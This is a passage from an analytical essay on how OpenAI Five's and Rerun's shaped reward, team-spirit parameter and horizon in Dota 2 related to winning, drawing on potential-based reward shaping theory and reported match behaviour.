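The record is much clearer for Rerun. Its developers planned the schedule in advance, using what they had learned from OpenAI Five, and phased in each change over one or two days.

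| Day the change began | Iteration | TrueSkill at that point | Change | Average gain per day until the next change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Training starts with τ at 0.3 | 16.2 |
| 13 | 15,000 | 210 | Team spirit from 0.3 to 0.8 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 23,000 | 232 | Horizon from 180 to 360 seconds | 1.0 |
| 33 | 43,000 | 245 | Entropy coefficient from 0.01 to 0.001 | 1.4 |
| 42 | 54,000 | 258 | Learning rate from 0.00005 to 0.000005 | Not reported |

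The entropy coefficient sets the size of the agent's bonus for varying its actions. A high value makes the agent explore, and lowering it lets the agent settle on the actions it has found to work best.

Rerun ended on 12 July 2019, day 55, according to Berner and colleagues' account of the compute it used. (They also give 12 June, but that would be before the last two changes.) It therefore spent roughly the first quarter of its training at τ = 0.3. In that time it rose from random play to a rating of 210, 44 points below the version that beat OG. Its heroes became very strong players even though each counted its own rewards almost 13 times as heavily as a teammate's.

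Rerun might have saved some days by raising team spirit (τ) sooner. In OpenAI's small early-training runs, a τ of 0.5 was the fastest setting for reaching a rating of 150. Rerun also used larger batches, which reduce the noise that makes shared rewards harder to learn from. Berner and colleagues call the schedule far from optimized, since Rerun was only their second run at that scale.

Progress slowed from 16.2 points a day to 3.1 after team spirit rose, but the first average includes the quick early climb from random play, when an agent can gain a lot just by learning to beat bad opponents. The slowdown is therefore not evidence that sharing did harm. Rerun gained 22 points in the week after the change, but this doesn't show that sharing helped, because Rerun was already improving and might have gained as much with team spirit still at 0.3.

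### What Rerun's success says about full sharing

Berner and colleagues had planned to take Rerun to the final settings of OpenAI Five, with team spirit (τ) at 1.0, a horizon of 840 seconds and a learning rate of 0.000001. They stopped before those changes because they only wanted to check that the final code could reproduce OpenAI Five's performance, and Rerun was already winning over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. Rerun's τ never went above 0.8.

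Full reward sharing was therefore not necessary to reach that level. Rerun's heroes still had an incentive to favor themselves, but they beat a team that had trained for months with rewards shared equally.

The two runs don't establish that a τ of 0.8 is better than 1, because any of the other differences between the agents could have outweighed the effect of τ. Berner and colleagues found that OpenAI Five, after all its surgeries, levelled off at a lower skill than an agent trained from scratch could reach. The two agents also finished with different horizons and learning rates.

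The timing of Rerun's lead also suggests that the cut in the learning rate, or simply more training, explains the last part of its improvement better than team spirit does. On day 42 Rerun was rated 4 points above the version that beat OG. A gap of 8.3 points means an 80% win rate, so Rerun was probably winning fewer than 80% of its games against that version. It reached 98% against the final OpenAI Five in the last 13 days of the run, after the learning rate had begun to fall. By then, team spirit had been at 0.8 for about four weeks.

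Berner and colleagues say that some of the changes made in OpenAI Five turned out not to matter, because Rerun worked without them. Their example is the increase in the horizon from 360 to 840 seconds. The same reasoning applies to the last increase in team spirit, from 0.8 to 1.0, though they don't mention it. Neither change was needed to match OpenAI Five, but either might still have made Rerun stronger.

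A better test would start from a single trained agent, as OpenAI's horizon experiment did. OpenAI could have trained three copies of Rerun from iteration 15,000, with team spirit set to 0.3, 0.8 and 1.0 and everything else the same. Berner and colleagues report no such experiment.

### The Divine Rapier problem

Divine Rapier is a valuable item that, unusually, falls to the ground when its owner dies, and a hero from either team can then pick it up. OpenAI's rules for the match on 5 August 2018 excluded it. OpenAI Five first trained with it that November, with team spirit at τ = 1, and the developers noticed no ill effects.

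Berner and colleagues got a different result when they set up Rerun with all the final items available. As the heroes began to use Divine Rapier, their reward per game and TrueSkill rating fell. Scripts chose the purchases, so the heroes presumably began using the item once they could earn enough gold to reach it in their scripted order. Berner and colleagues call the decline a negative feedback loop. When they repeated the experiment without letting heroes buy Divine Rapier, the rating kept improving.

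They hypothesize that an item that changes hands makes the reward in a game more variable, which stops the network from learning a reliable value function. They suggest that OpenAI Five avoided the problem because its team spirit was already 1 when the item was introduced.

The reward table has no entry for dropping or picking up an item, so the variation would have to come from what the holder does with it, such as killing more heroes. Suppose that whoever holds the item earns an extra 10 points of Solo reward over the next few minutes. Including the zero-sum subtraction, the original owner's share of that reward depends on who has the item:

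| Who holds the item | Owner's share at τ = 0.3 | At τ = 0.8 | At τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner | 7.6 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| A teammate | 0.6 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| An enemy | −2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |

If the owner dies and a teammate picks up the item, the owner loses 7 points at τ = 0.3 and nothing at τ = 1. If an enemy gets it, the loss is 9.6 points at τ = 0.3 and 4 at τ = 1. Full sharing removes the first kind of swing and reduces the second. (Training divided rewards by their standard deviation, which also shrinks as heroes share more, so the reduction in the second case is less useful than it looks.)

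This is compatible with the argument that sharing adds noise, because the two apply to different kinds of events. Averaging adds noise when teammates earn rewards independently, since each hero's reward then includes events it had nothing to do with. But when an item passes from one teammate to another, averaging cancels one hero's gain against the other's loss.

The ban shows that the item set off the decline, but not why. Berner and colleagues don't report how much the reward varied or how accurate the value function was, with or without the item. They also don't report a run that allowed the item from the start with τ = 1, which would have tested whether full sharing protects against the decline.

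OpenAI Five and Rerun differed in more than team spirit when they first encountered Divine Rapier. OpenAI Five had been training for five months, so it already had a good value function and knew how to play without the item. That experience might have been enough to handle the disruption at any level of team spirit. Berner and colleagues also don't say when Rerun's decline began. If it began after day 13, team spirit was already at 0.8 or rising toward it. In the example above, an owner whose item goes to a teammate loses only 2 points at 0.8, instead of 7, so low team spirit would be a much weaker explanation for the decline.

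## How far the shaped reward departed from winning

Full sharing gave OpenAI Five's heroes a common goal, but that goal was still to maximize the shaped reward. A theorem from 1999 gives the condition under which designers can add rewards to a task without changing which behavior is best. OpenAI's reward resembled the kind the theorem covers but did not meet the condition, so the policy with the highest shaped reward was not guaranteed to win the most games.

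### Rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, considered an agent that already has a reward for its task and also receives an extra one whenever it moves from a state s to a state s′. They proved that the best policies stay the same if the extra reward has the form

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, and Φ is the potential function, which gives every state a score. The designer may choose any scores. In chess, Φ could be the value of a player's pieces minus the value of the opponent's.

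The proof works because the extra rewards cancel. Over three steps, from s₀ to s₃, their discounted total is

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Each score in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives the result for a game of N steps:

total with shaping = total without shaping + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

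The agent cannot influence the state it starts in, so Φ(s₀) has no effect on its choices. But it can influence how the game ends, so the guarantee holds only if Φ is zero at every ending. Grześ illustrates this with a choice between an ending with a reward of 0 and one with a reward of 100. If the first has a potential of 1,000 and the second a potential of 10, the agent compares 1,000γ with 100 + 10γ and prefers the first whenever γ is above about 0.1. If both potentials are zero, it prefers the second.

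The extra rewards therefore give an agent points early, when they help it learn, and take them back by the end. Otherwise, an agent can gain reward by going round in circles. Klassen's (2016) slides on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give the example of an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal. It earned reward for riding toward the goal and lost none for riding away, so it learned to circle.

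The abstract of *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also gives the theorem's converse, that any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the task.

### The guarantee with several agents

In a game with several agents, the best policy for one depends on what the others do, so the counterpart of a best policy is a Nash equilibrium. Devlin and Kudenko proved in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (2011) that potential-based shaping leaves a game's Nash equilibria unchanged, however many of the agents receive it. If the other agents' policies stay fixed, each agent faces an ordinary single-agent task, so the 1999 theorem applies to its best response. Lu and colleagues independently proved a similar result that allows each agent its own potential function.

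Shaping can also change the equilibria of a game with several agents if the potential is not zero when the game ends. Grześ considers a game in which the first of two agents can choose a safe outcome that yields 9 for both, or a gamble that yields 10 if the two then match their actions and −10 if they don't. Failing to match is not an equilibrium in the original game. If the designer leaves a potential of 30 on the mismatched ending, its reward rises from −10 to 20 (with no discounting), and failing to match becomes an equilibrium.

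Even correct shaping can change how agents explore, and therefore which equilibrium they reach. Devlin and Kudenko showed that, for a common class of learning algorithms, it has the same effect as using Φ as each agent's initial estimate of how good each state is. So if OpenAI had followed the theorem exactly, its heroes might still have learned a different style of play from heroes trained only on winning.

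### Where OpenAI's reward broke the conditions

Berner and colleagues write that their reward is "modeled loosely after potential-based shaping functions" and that the theorem's guarantees do not apply. They don't explain why, but several reasons appear if we compare their reward with the formula and treat the Win term as the original task.

In the team's 2018 description, a hero's reward was the increase in its score from one step to the next, Φ(s′) − Φ(s). The correct formula, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), includes the discount factor γ, which is very close to 1 but applies at every step. With it, a team that holds a higher score loses a small amount, (1 − γ)Φ, at each step. For the 2.25 points from a tier 1 tower, this comes to about 0.16 points a minute at OpenAI Five's final horizon of 840 seconds. Over time, these losses cancel whatever the team gained by taking the tower early.

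Discounting gave OpenAI Five's heroes a reason to hurry even if the timing made no difference to who won. Leaving game-time weighting aside, a tower taken immediately was worth 2.25 points to each hero, while one taken ten minutes later was worth only 1.10 after discounting.

A potential depends only on the current state, so two identical positions must have the same score. Health, mana and the condition of buildings fit this description. Gold does not, because heroes earned reward each time they gained it and gave none back when they spent or lost it. A hero that lost 200 gold by dying and then earned it back had the same gold as before but had collected 1.2 more points of reward. The fixed penalty for dying took away 1 point, which offsets the reward for earning back up to 167 gold.

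The reward for the Aegis worked in the same way. Each hero got 5 points when the team took the Aegis, kept them after the item was used up, and could earn another 5 the next time the team killed Roshan. Under a potential that gave 5 points for holding the Aegis, the heroes would have lost those points once it was used up. Before game-time weighting, taking three Aegises in a game was worth 15 points to each hero, compared with 10 for a victory.

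In theory, a designer could fix these terms by including the running totals in the state. Two positions with different lifetime earnings would then count as different states, and "total gold earned" would be a valid potential. The reward function would still have to subtract the whole amount from the heroes' reward at the end of the game.

OpenAI's reward did not take back shaped points when the game ended. Because of the zero-sum subtraction, a team kept the points for its lead over the enemy. Suppose a team gains a lead of 1,000 gold per hero around minute 20. After game-time weighting, that lead is worth 2.16 points to each hero. If the team then loses at minute 35, each hero loses 5.84 points for the defeat but keeps the 2.16, which offsets more than a third of the loss.

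The value function estimated the reward from the rest of the game after each 34-second piece of training data, so the end of a piece did not count as an ending in this sense.

**Game-time weighting.** Potential-based shaping allows rewards to shrink as the game goes on, because the clock is part of the state and the potential Φ can depend on it. But the shrinking factor has to apply to the whole score, including what a team has already earned, and OpenAI's system applied it only to new changes.

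Suppose a team destroys a tier 1 tower at minute 10 and loses one of its own at minute 30. The teams are then level on towers, but each hero on the first team has earned 1.35 points and lost 0.49, a net gain of 0.86 before discounting. With a true potential, each hero's total would have fallen from 1.35 to 0.49 over those twenty minutes as the lead lost value, and then to zero when the team lost its own tower. The weighting therefore favored trades in which a team gained something early and gave up the same thing later.

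Devlin and Kudenko's *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* extended the guarantees to potentials that change during training, so OpenAI's occasional adjustments to its weights would not have been a problem by themselves.

Partial team spirit did not by itself violate the conditions either. If every hero's extra reward came from a potential, a blend of the five heroes' extra rewards would too, and so would the result of subtracting the enemy's average. The Win term went in full to all five heroes, so a win gave each of them the same reward at every τ.

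Sharing mattered because the Solo rewards did not come from potentials, so any gold or experience rewards that did not cancel by the end of a game remained in the heroes' totals. The team spirit parameter, τ, determined how these leftover points were divided among the heroes. At τ = 0.8, a hero's own leftover points counted 2.25 times as much toward its reward as a teammate's, so the five heroes had slightly different goals. At τ = 1, they had the same goal, which still included the leftover points.

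### A tower now or a better chance of winning

A reward that fails the 1999 result's general condition may still leave the best policies unchanged in a particular game. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends that result by characterizing every change to a reward that preserves the best policies in a particular task. For OpenAI's reward, though, it is easy to construct a case where the plan with the higher reward is less likely to win.

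Suppose a team is ten minutes into a game, with the horizon at 840 seconds, and has two options:

- Attack now, destroy a tier 1 tower at once, and win the game with a probability of 50%.
- Wait, destroy the same tower ten minutes later, and win with a probability of 60%.

The game ends at minute 35 either way, and everything else earns the same reward.

At minute 35, a victory earns each hero 5.84 points and a defeat loses each hero the same amount. Discounted back to minute 10, that is 0.98 points. Attacking earns 1.35 points for the tower and nothing on average for the result, since victory and defeat are equally likely. Waiting earns about 0.6 points, with 0.40 for the later tower and 0.20 for the better chance of winning. Training would therefore favor the attack. Waiting would have to raise the chance of winning by 49 percentage points, to 99%, to earn as much as attacking. If the tower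 reward had come from a true potential, it would have canceled out of both plans, and waiting would have earned more.

Most of this effect occurs early in the game. At minute 30, with five minutes left, the reward for a tier 1 tower would justify giving up only about 6 percentage points of the chance of winning, even if the team would otherwise never take the tower.

The example depends heavily on assuming that everything else earns the same reward. A team with a better chance of winning will usually go on to collect more gold, get more kills and destroy more buildings, all of which bring its heroes reward. OpenAI chose to reward these things because players generally agree that they are good. The shaped reward is more likely to favor the worse plan when the better plan's advantage is something the reward table leaves out, such as seeing more of the map or having a powerful ability ready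 for the next fight. Even then, the value function can learn to predict the later rewards from such an advantage, if they come soon enough.

### Training five heroes on the result alone

OpenAI also ran a small experiment with the full five-on-five game in which it removed the intermediate rewards and gave agents a reward only for winning or losing. The run reached a TrueSkill rating of 155. OpenAI's hand-scripted agent has a rating of 100 in the description of this experiment and around 105 elsewhere in the paper, so the team trained with the sparse reward beat it consistently.

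A team of five, making some 100,000 decisions per game, learned to play competently from only the final result. Berner and colleagues call this surprising, and it qualifies their statement that the extra signals were important for successful training. But the team learned far more slowly than the baseline with the shaped reward, and its rating was 99 points below that of the version that beat OG, although that version had far more training.

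The researchers watched the sparse-reward agent's games and judged that it played the opening less effectively but had learned to coordinate fights late in the game. This is to be expected given the timing of the reward. A fight just before the ancient falls is obviously connected to the result, while thousands of decisions come between a last hit in the second minute and the end of the game.

The sparse-reward run had a horizon of one hour, compared with 180 seconds for the baseline. At the start of a 45-minute game, a one-hour horizon gives the final result nearly half its full weight. A 180-second horizon would give it about three ten-millionths, so the agent would have learned almost nothing about the opening.

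The longer horizon also brings the sparse reward closer to the true goal of winning, because discounting can make an agent prefer a quicker win to a likelier one. Suppose the penalty for losing equals the reward for winning. With an 840-second horizon, an 80% chance of winning in ten minutes is worth more than a certain win in twenty (0.29 against 0.24 of the full reward). With a one-hour horizon, the certain win is worth more (0.72 against 0.51).

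But this comparison changed both the reward and the horizon, so some of the slow learning could come from the longer horizon and not from the missing rewards. A long horizon adds noise because each action's estimated value depends on more of what happens later. Running the shaped reward with a one-hour horizon would have separated the two effects, but Berner and colleagues report no such run.

The experiment was smaller than the main run, so it doesn't show how large the sparse reward's disadvantage would have been at full scale. The disadvantage might have been smaller, because larger batches would have reduced the effect of noise in a reward that arrives once per game. But it might have grown if the agent had reached a level where it could improve only by refining its opening.

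The experiment measured how quickly agents learned, not how good they could eventually become. Agents trained on a sparse reward can learn slowly and still end up with the better policy. In the football experiments by Wang and colleagues, players trained only on goals improved slowly but finished joint highest. To find out whether the same would happen in Dota 2, OpenAI would have needed to train both kinds of agent until neither improved, or continue training the finished OpenAI Five on victory alone. Berner and colleagues call the trade-offs of sparse rewards an interesting subject for future work.

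### The one-on-one experiment

OpenAI had already run a similar test on its one-on-one bot, which normally trained with rewards for things like last hits and kills. With a reward based only on whether it won or lost, the bot learned about ten times more slowly, and its progress partly levelled off midway through training, whereas OpenAI's learning curves were usually smooth. It reached a rating of 70, which OpenAI described as semi-professional level, while the best one-on-one bot was rated 90.

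A one-on-one game is an easier test because no teammates' actions could explain the result. The ratings probably don't use the same scale as the later five-on-five ratings, so the 70 here can't be compared with the 155 there. The gap between 70 and 90 also reflects differences in both reward and effort. The sparse-reward bot trained on 4,500 processor cores and 16 graphics processors, while its rival was the best bot the project had produced. OpenAI doesn't say how much computing the rival used.

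OpenAI found by accident that at least one special reward may have been unnecessary. It had used a reward to teach its one-on-one bot creep blocking, in which a player walks in front of friendly creeps to slow them down so that the two sides meet in a more favorable place. Later, a team member left a two-on-two model training while he went on vacation, and returned to find that it had learned to block creeps without that reward. OpenAI doesn't say that it had removed the other shaped rewards, so this shows only that longer training can replace a reward for one specific behavior.

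### A better agent with the same reward

The 128 parameters left over from the randomized team spirit experiment gave a more direct sign of a gap between shaped reward and winning. With them set to zero, the agent won about 55% of its games against the original while earning about the same shaped reward.

Those parameters were a fixed input that did not depend on anything in the game. Berner and colleagues point out that removing them and adjusting a set of constants in the next layer would have left the network mathematically equivalent. Setting them to zero therefore shifted the same constants in every situation and gave the agent no new information or ability. When the researchers moved the parameters in other, random directions, the agent always got worse.

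The 55% win rate was a modest improvement, equivalent to a TrueSkill gap of roughly 1.2 points if the usual conversion holds for small gaps. Berner and colleagues don't report how many games the figure is based on, but they describe the evidence as clear.

The gap in reward may also have been modest. An agent that wins 55% of its games and loses 45% gains, on average, a tenth of the value of a victory per game. For a game that ends at minute 35, that is about 0.6 points per hero before discounting, the same amount a hero could earn at minute 20 by collecting about 270 gold. If the total reward stayed exactly the same, the altered agent must have earned 0.6 points less from everything else. If it stayed approximately the same, as the paper says, the agent could have earned the extra 0.6 points without a noticeable change in the total.

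Either way, the finding shows that an agent could become better at winning with little or no visible change in its shaped reward. It doesn't show that a higher shaped reward made the agent worse at winning, and we can't estimate from one accidental discovery how many similar improvements training missed.

### The level 25 bug

The June 2018 version trained with a bug in its reward that gave heroes a large penalty for reaching level 25, then the highest level in the game. Higher levels make heroes stronger, so the bug penalized something that helps a team win.

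OpenAI found and fixed the bug only after the code had produced agents that beat good amateurs. That version had beaten staff and audience teams. It had also won two of its first three games against an amateur team in the 93rd percentile of players, and two of its first three against a semi-professional team in the 99th. OpenAI published a chart comparing the original code with a version that fixed several bugs, and said that it is possible to beat good humans "while still hiding serious bugs".

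The penalty probably did limited damage because it applied late. The four games that the June version played at OpenAI's internal event lasted between 15 and 32 minutes, which leaves heroes little time to reach the top level. Game-time weighting would also have reduced a penalty at minute 40 to 13% of its original size, and with a short horizon, the penalty would not have affected the heroes' play for most of the game. When it did apply, training would have encouraged them to finish the game sooner or stop collecting experience. OpenAI doesn't report whether they did either, or how large the penalty was. The corrected version also fixed other problems, such as rare crashes during training, so the chart can't isolate this bug's effect.

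A common worry about training on a hand-written goal is that optimization will magnify any small error in it. The forum post *jsevillamol's shortform* cites OpenAI Five as a system that performed well despite a seriously flawed reward, but calls the case "hardly conclusive" and suggests deliberately distorting a reward to see how much distortion it takes before behavior breaks down. The level 25 bug is a weak test of that kind because heroes seldom reached that level. An equally large penalty for reaching level 2 would have affected every game from its first minutes, and the developers would probably have noticed it at once.

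## Which habits of play can be traced to the reward

The level 25 bug had no reported effect on how the heroes played, and the effects of most reward terms are nearly as hard to identify in actual games. Berner and colleagues write that OpenAI Five's style is difficult to analyze rigorously and is "likely influenced by our shaped reward function", but they don't say which habits they mean. Players, journalists and OpenAI's own staff described many habits between June 2018 and the match against OG, and the reward table often has a line that seems to explain one.

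A match between a habit and a line in the reward function is weak evidence that the reward caused the habit. During development, OpenAI also changed the hero pool, the couriers, the horizon and team spirit, and the network practiced only against itself and its past versions. The case for each habit therefore depends on who reported it and for which version, whether the reward predicts it, what else could have produced it, and whether anyone tested the link by changing the reward. OpenAI published two experiments that changed the reward. One removed the shaped rewards altogether, and the other removed the penalty for being in the wrong lane. Nearly all the other evidence comes from people watching games.

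### Five heroes in one lane

At one stage of the project, Berner and colleagues noticed that all five heroes tended to stay together in a single lane and fight any opponent they met. They called this a "local minimum", meaning a strategy that small changes make worse even though a very different strategy would be better. They traced the habit to the reward, because staying together increased the team's reward in the short term but reduced it in the long term, when the team lost the resources of the other two lanes.

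A rough calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose each lane supplies six melee creeps and two ranged creeps a minute. With the 2019 weights, last hits on all of them earn 1.6 points, so a team that abandons two lanes gives up 3.2 points a minute. Destroying a tier 1 tower earns the team 11.25 points. If five heroes can do that within three and a half minutes, they gain more reward than they lose, even without any kills. (With the larger last-hit reward in the 2018 description, they would have to do it in under a minute and a half.) But a tower can be destroyed only once, while creeps keep arriving, and heroes who miss out on gold are weaker later. At a horizon of 60 seconds, where OpenAI Five's training started, a loss five minutes away counts for less than 1% of its size, compared with 70% at a horizon of 840 seconds.

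Self-play would have maintained the habit of staying together. The same network controlled the enemy heroes, which also stayed together, so a hero that went off to farm another lane left four teammates to fight five opponents.

OpenAI responded with lane assignment. According to its June 2018 description, the system assigned each hero to a random subset of the lanes at the start of a training game and, until a randomly chosen time, penalized it for leaving them. The penalty was 0.15 points per second. A hero lost 2.25 points for fifteen seconds in the wrong lane, as much as it gained from a tier 1 tower, and 9 points for a full minute, three times the loss for dying from full health. The network received the assignments as an input, so it could learn to follow them and still roam when they no longer applied.

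OpenAI later trained agents with and without lane assignments and found that the assignments "provided little benefit". Berner and colleagues concluded that they may not have been necessary in the end. This is only partial evidence against the idea that the shaped reward alone traps heroes in one lane, because Berner and colleagues don't report whether the heroes bunched together again without the penalty. If the test used the usual settings of OpenAI's small experiments, its horizon was 180 seconds, so a loss five minutes away counted for 19% of its size. The longer horizon may have removed the problem the penalty was meant to solve.

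The penalty for leaving an assigned lane doesn't seem to have produced a habit either. Human teams usually give heroes an area of the map and reassign them only occasionally. The final OpenAI Five moved its heroes back and forth much more often, which is the opposite of what the penalty would suggest. Perhaps the random lane assignments taught every hero to play everywhere, but nobody has checked.

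### Group fights and constant pressure

Early in training, according to Berner and colleagues, OpenAI Five prioritized large group fights over gathering resources. With an early lead it could win in under 20 minutes, but it fell behind if its opponents avoided fighting. It had no way to recover, and these losses often took more than 45 minutes.

The match record fits this description. Through The International in August 2018, the June version and OpenAI Five won seven of the listed games against human teams and lost five. The wins averaged 22 minutes and the losses 44. Five of the wins ended in a surrender, which shortens a game, but the gap is still large. The first listed win to take more than 32 minutes came in October, when OpenAI Five beat Team Lithium in 49 minutes.

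The agents' preference for fighting weakened with more training. Later agents still relied on group battles when they were ahead, but avoided fights and collected gold when they were behind.

After the zero-sum subtraction, a solo kill of a level 10 hero was worth about 5 points to the killer's team, or more than 30 last hits on melee creeps with the 2019 weights. But the other team lost the same 5 points, so a fight between equal teams was worth nothing on average. The reward gave a team a reason to fight when it expected to win and to avoid fighting when it didn't. The later agents behaved more like this than the early ones, which probably couldn't judge their chances yet. The early agents had also trained against copies of themselves that fought just as readily, so they would rarely have met an opponent that refused. The agent that OpenAI trained on victory alone learned to coordinate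 late fights without any reward for kills.

OpenAI explained the constant attacking differently. Until 18 August 2018, each hero had its own invulnerable courier. OpenAI wrote in *The International 2018* (2018) that the extra couriers led to the system's "signature high-pressure playstyle", because they kept delivering healing items and the heroes never had to go home to recover. The switch to a single courier gives a rough test of this explanation. Mike Cook, a games researcher at the University of Falmouth, commented live on OpenAI Five's loss to paiN Gaming four days later. According to a Reddit thread that relayed his comments, the change seemed to have made OpenAI Five less aggressive.

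The Register's *Game over, machines* describes the bots as more aggressive in the next day's match than in the first, although they still had only one courier. This complicates the courier explanation, but two games against different opponents can't settle the matter. The courier explanation still has some before-and-after evidence behind it, while no reward term for fighting does.

OpenAI reported that the June 2018 version moved from the early game to the middle game faster than its opponents, by ambushing heroes who had gone too far forward and grouping up to take towers before the other team could respond. It also repeatedly gave up its own safe lane, which is easier for its side to defend, in exchange for control of the enemy's safe lane.

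The reward gives a fairly clear reason to expect this lane trade, since game-time weighting and discounting both favored gaining a tower now and losing one later. But the free healing also made early attacks easier, and professional teams had already adopted the same trade because it forces the fight onto ground that is hard for the opponent to defend. A team trained only to win might therefore have discovered it too.

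### Stolen kills and selfless players

Gershgorn reported in June 2018, in his own paraphrase, that the bots at first learned to act selfishly and steal kills from each other. He quotes OpenAI engineer Brooke Chan only on what happened once team spirit went up, when the heroes "start caring more about team fighting, and saving one another".

The reward gave heroes with low team spirit a reason to steal kills. If two heroes bring down a level 10 opponent together, the one that lands the last blow gains an extra 0.43 points without sharing (the gold minus the deduction for a kill), 0.30 at τ = 0.3 and nothing at τ = 1. The gain for killing a level 1 opponent is only 0.04 points, even without sharing. Gold for assists would reduce these gains. The deduction for kills therefore removed most of the incentive to steal them in the opening minutes.

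Heroes that take teammates' kills for the reward would be hard for a spectator to distinguish from heroes that simply attack whatever is within reach. To tell them apart, OpenAI would have had to count how often heroes took kills that teammates were about to make, in agents trained at different values of τ, but it published no such count.

By the end of its training, the June version shared its rewards almost completely. Blitz, a professional Dota commentator who also played against it, said it felt like "five selfless players that know a good general strategy". The reward formula predicts this, but five copies of one network with nearly the same view of the map might also look selfless to someone used to human teams, in which players misread each other and compete for status. The selflessness was also limited, because the heroes couldn't use healing items on each other until OpenAI added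 that action in December 2018.

The Verge's report on the loss to paiN, *Humans grab victory in first of three Dota 2 matches against OpenAI* (2018), describes how the bots gave up isolated heroes that a human team might have tried, and failed, to save. Full reward sharing can produce both this habit and the rescues Chan described, though the two seem to conflict. At τ = 1, a rescue is worthwhile if it is more likely to save the teammate than to get the rescuer killed, assuming equally valuable heroes, so it is not worth risking a hero for a teammate who has no chance of surviving.

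### Who got the gold

OpenAI noted in June 2018 that its bots gave support heroes a lot of gold and experience early, which human teams don't usually do. It thought this helped the team's damage peak sooner, so the heroes could press their advantage and finish the game fast.

The reward had no term for which hero should hold the gold, so the only reason to favor a core hero was what that hero might do with the gold later. The June version's final horizon of about 440 seconds discounted a benefit 20 minutes away to about 7% of its value. Such a reward should produce an even spread of gold.

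But later agents concentrated their resources in the strongest heroes, as human teams do. The weight on gold was the same in 2019 as in 2018, so it can't explain the change. The longer horizon might, because it tripled the value of a benefit 20 minutes away, to 24% of the value of an immediate one, before game-time weighting. The hero pool might also explain it. OpenAI listed "mirror match" among the restrictions it lifted before the August 2018 games, so in June both teams had always played the same five heroes (Necrophos, Sniper, Viper, Crystal Maiden and Lich), and the remark about supports is based on that one line-up.

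The script that bought items may also have contributed. An extra output of the network predicted how each hero would rank in wealth within its team at the end of the game, and the script used this prediction to choose who bought shared items such as wards, which reveal part of the map. As human teams usually do, it had the poorest heroes buy them, which helped the rich heroes stay rich independently of the reward.

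### The trips to Roshan

During the loss to paiN, the bots kept going after Roshan, the monster that drops the Aegis. *Humans grab victory in first of three Dota 2 matches against OpenAI* calls this an "unusual fixation". Some trips gave key heroes an extra life, but others left the bots' territory undefended. According to the Reddit thread, the bots made two trips and even sacrificed part of their base. WIN.gg's *Dota 2 pros defeat advanced AI, save humanity* also complained that they spent too much time in Roshan's pit, and The Register reported that in the second match they lost two towers while fighting him.

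The reward for the Aegis, 5 points to every hero, could explain why a team neglects its outer towers to kill Roshan. Each hero loses 4.5 points when two tier 1 towers fall, so trading them for the Aegis still leaves a gain of 0.5. Losing two tier 2 towers, or a single barracks, takes 6 points from each hero, which is more than the Aegis gives. The reward therefore wouldn't explain why a team would knowingly give up its base for Roshan, unless the Aegis helped it make up the loss.

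It is also unclear whether the term existed yet, since it is missing from the 2018 reward description. The developers may have introduced it when they added Roshan to the game that summer, but no published record gives a date.

OpenAI randomized Roshan's health in training to teach heroes about him, which could have produced the same habit. If the values were evenly spread, he had on average half as much health in training games as in a match. A network trained against a weaker Roshan might send heroes to him too often and keep them there too long. The final network received Roshan's maximum health as an input, so it could distinguish a weak Roshan from a strong one, but Berner and colleagues don't say when they added that input.

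According to the log of changes to OpenAI Five, on 3 October 2018, six weeks after the two losses, the developers added or changed an input on when Roshan would return after being killed. Before that, the heroes may have had to walk to his pit to check whether he was back. Those trips would look like a fixation on Roshan but would have little to do with the size of any reward.

Berner and colleagues don't mention more frequent Roshan visits when they list how the final agent differed from human players, even though the Aegis certainly carried a reward of 5 points by then. This counts against the reward explanation. OpenAI could have settled the question by training one agent with the Aegis reward and one without, then counting each agent's visits to Roshan.

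A commenter in the Reddit thread objected that the bots gave the Aegis to supports, who contribute less to a fight than the heroes who deal the damage. This complaint is easier to connect to the reward, because under the 2019 term all five heroes earned the same 5 points whoever picked up the Aegis. As with gold, the heroes could learn who should carry it only from what happened afterwards.

### Plenty of kills and no plan

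OpenAI Five killed more heroes than paiN did but still lost. PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players* (2018) reported that in both games at The International, the bots kept pace on kills but rarely on gold, and fell behind when they had to roam the map and complete objectives. Cook wrote that the bots play very well from moment to moment but "seem bad on macro-level decisions". In The Verge's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 defeat is still a win for artificial intelligence* (2018), he said of the bots, "If they can see a kill, they take it", and added that human players would relax after winning a fight, expecting the bots to retreat, but the bots would attack again.

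OpenAI rewarded the bots for gold as well as kills, so the kill reward alone may not explain why they chased kills. A team trailing by 1,000 gold per hero also trailed by 6 points of reward per hero before game-time weighting, about as much as each hero would lose with a barracks. An agent that was good at maximizing the shaped reward would have worked hard to avoid such a deficit. The bots' losses therefore seem to reflect a failure to pursue the given goal over a long enough stretch of the game, more than successful pursuit of the wrong goal.

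The horizon can't be the whole explanation either. *OpenAI's Dota 2 defeat is still a win for artificial intelligence* gives the bots' "reward half-life" as 14 minutes. That is 840 seconds, the final horizon of OpenAI Five, so the figure is presumably the horizon, which corresponds to a half-life of just under ten minutes. If that is right, the team that lost to paiN was already training with the same horizon as the team that beat OG in April 2019. Game-time weighting did make long plans less attractive, because together with discounting it reduced the reward for a kill or a tower 20 minutes later to about 9% of its value, but this was true for both teams.

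Self-play explains at least one failure better than the reward does. In the second match, one of the Chinese players built up his hero while the other four kept the bots busy. The bots didn't seem to react, and by the end that hero was strong enough to devastate them. Cook called this a natural style for humans and "extreme long-term planning" for the bots. If OpenAI Five still spread its gold as evenly as the June version did, it would rarely have faced such a hero in self-play. PC Gamer also describes the human teams trapping bots in positions they hadn't learned to escape, which again suggests unfamiliar opponents more than a faulty reward.

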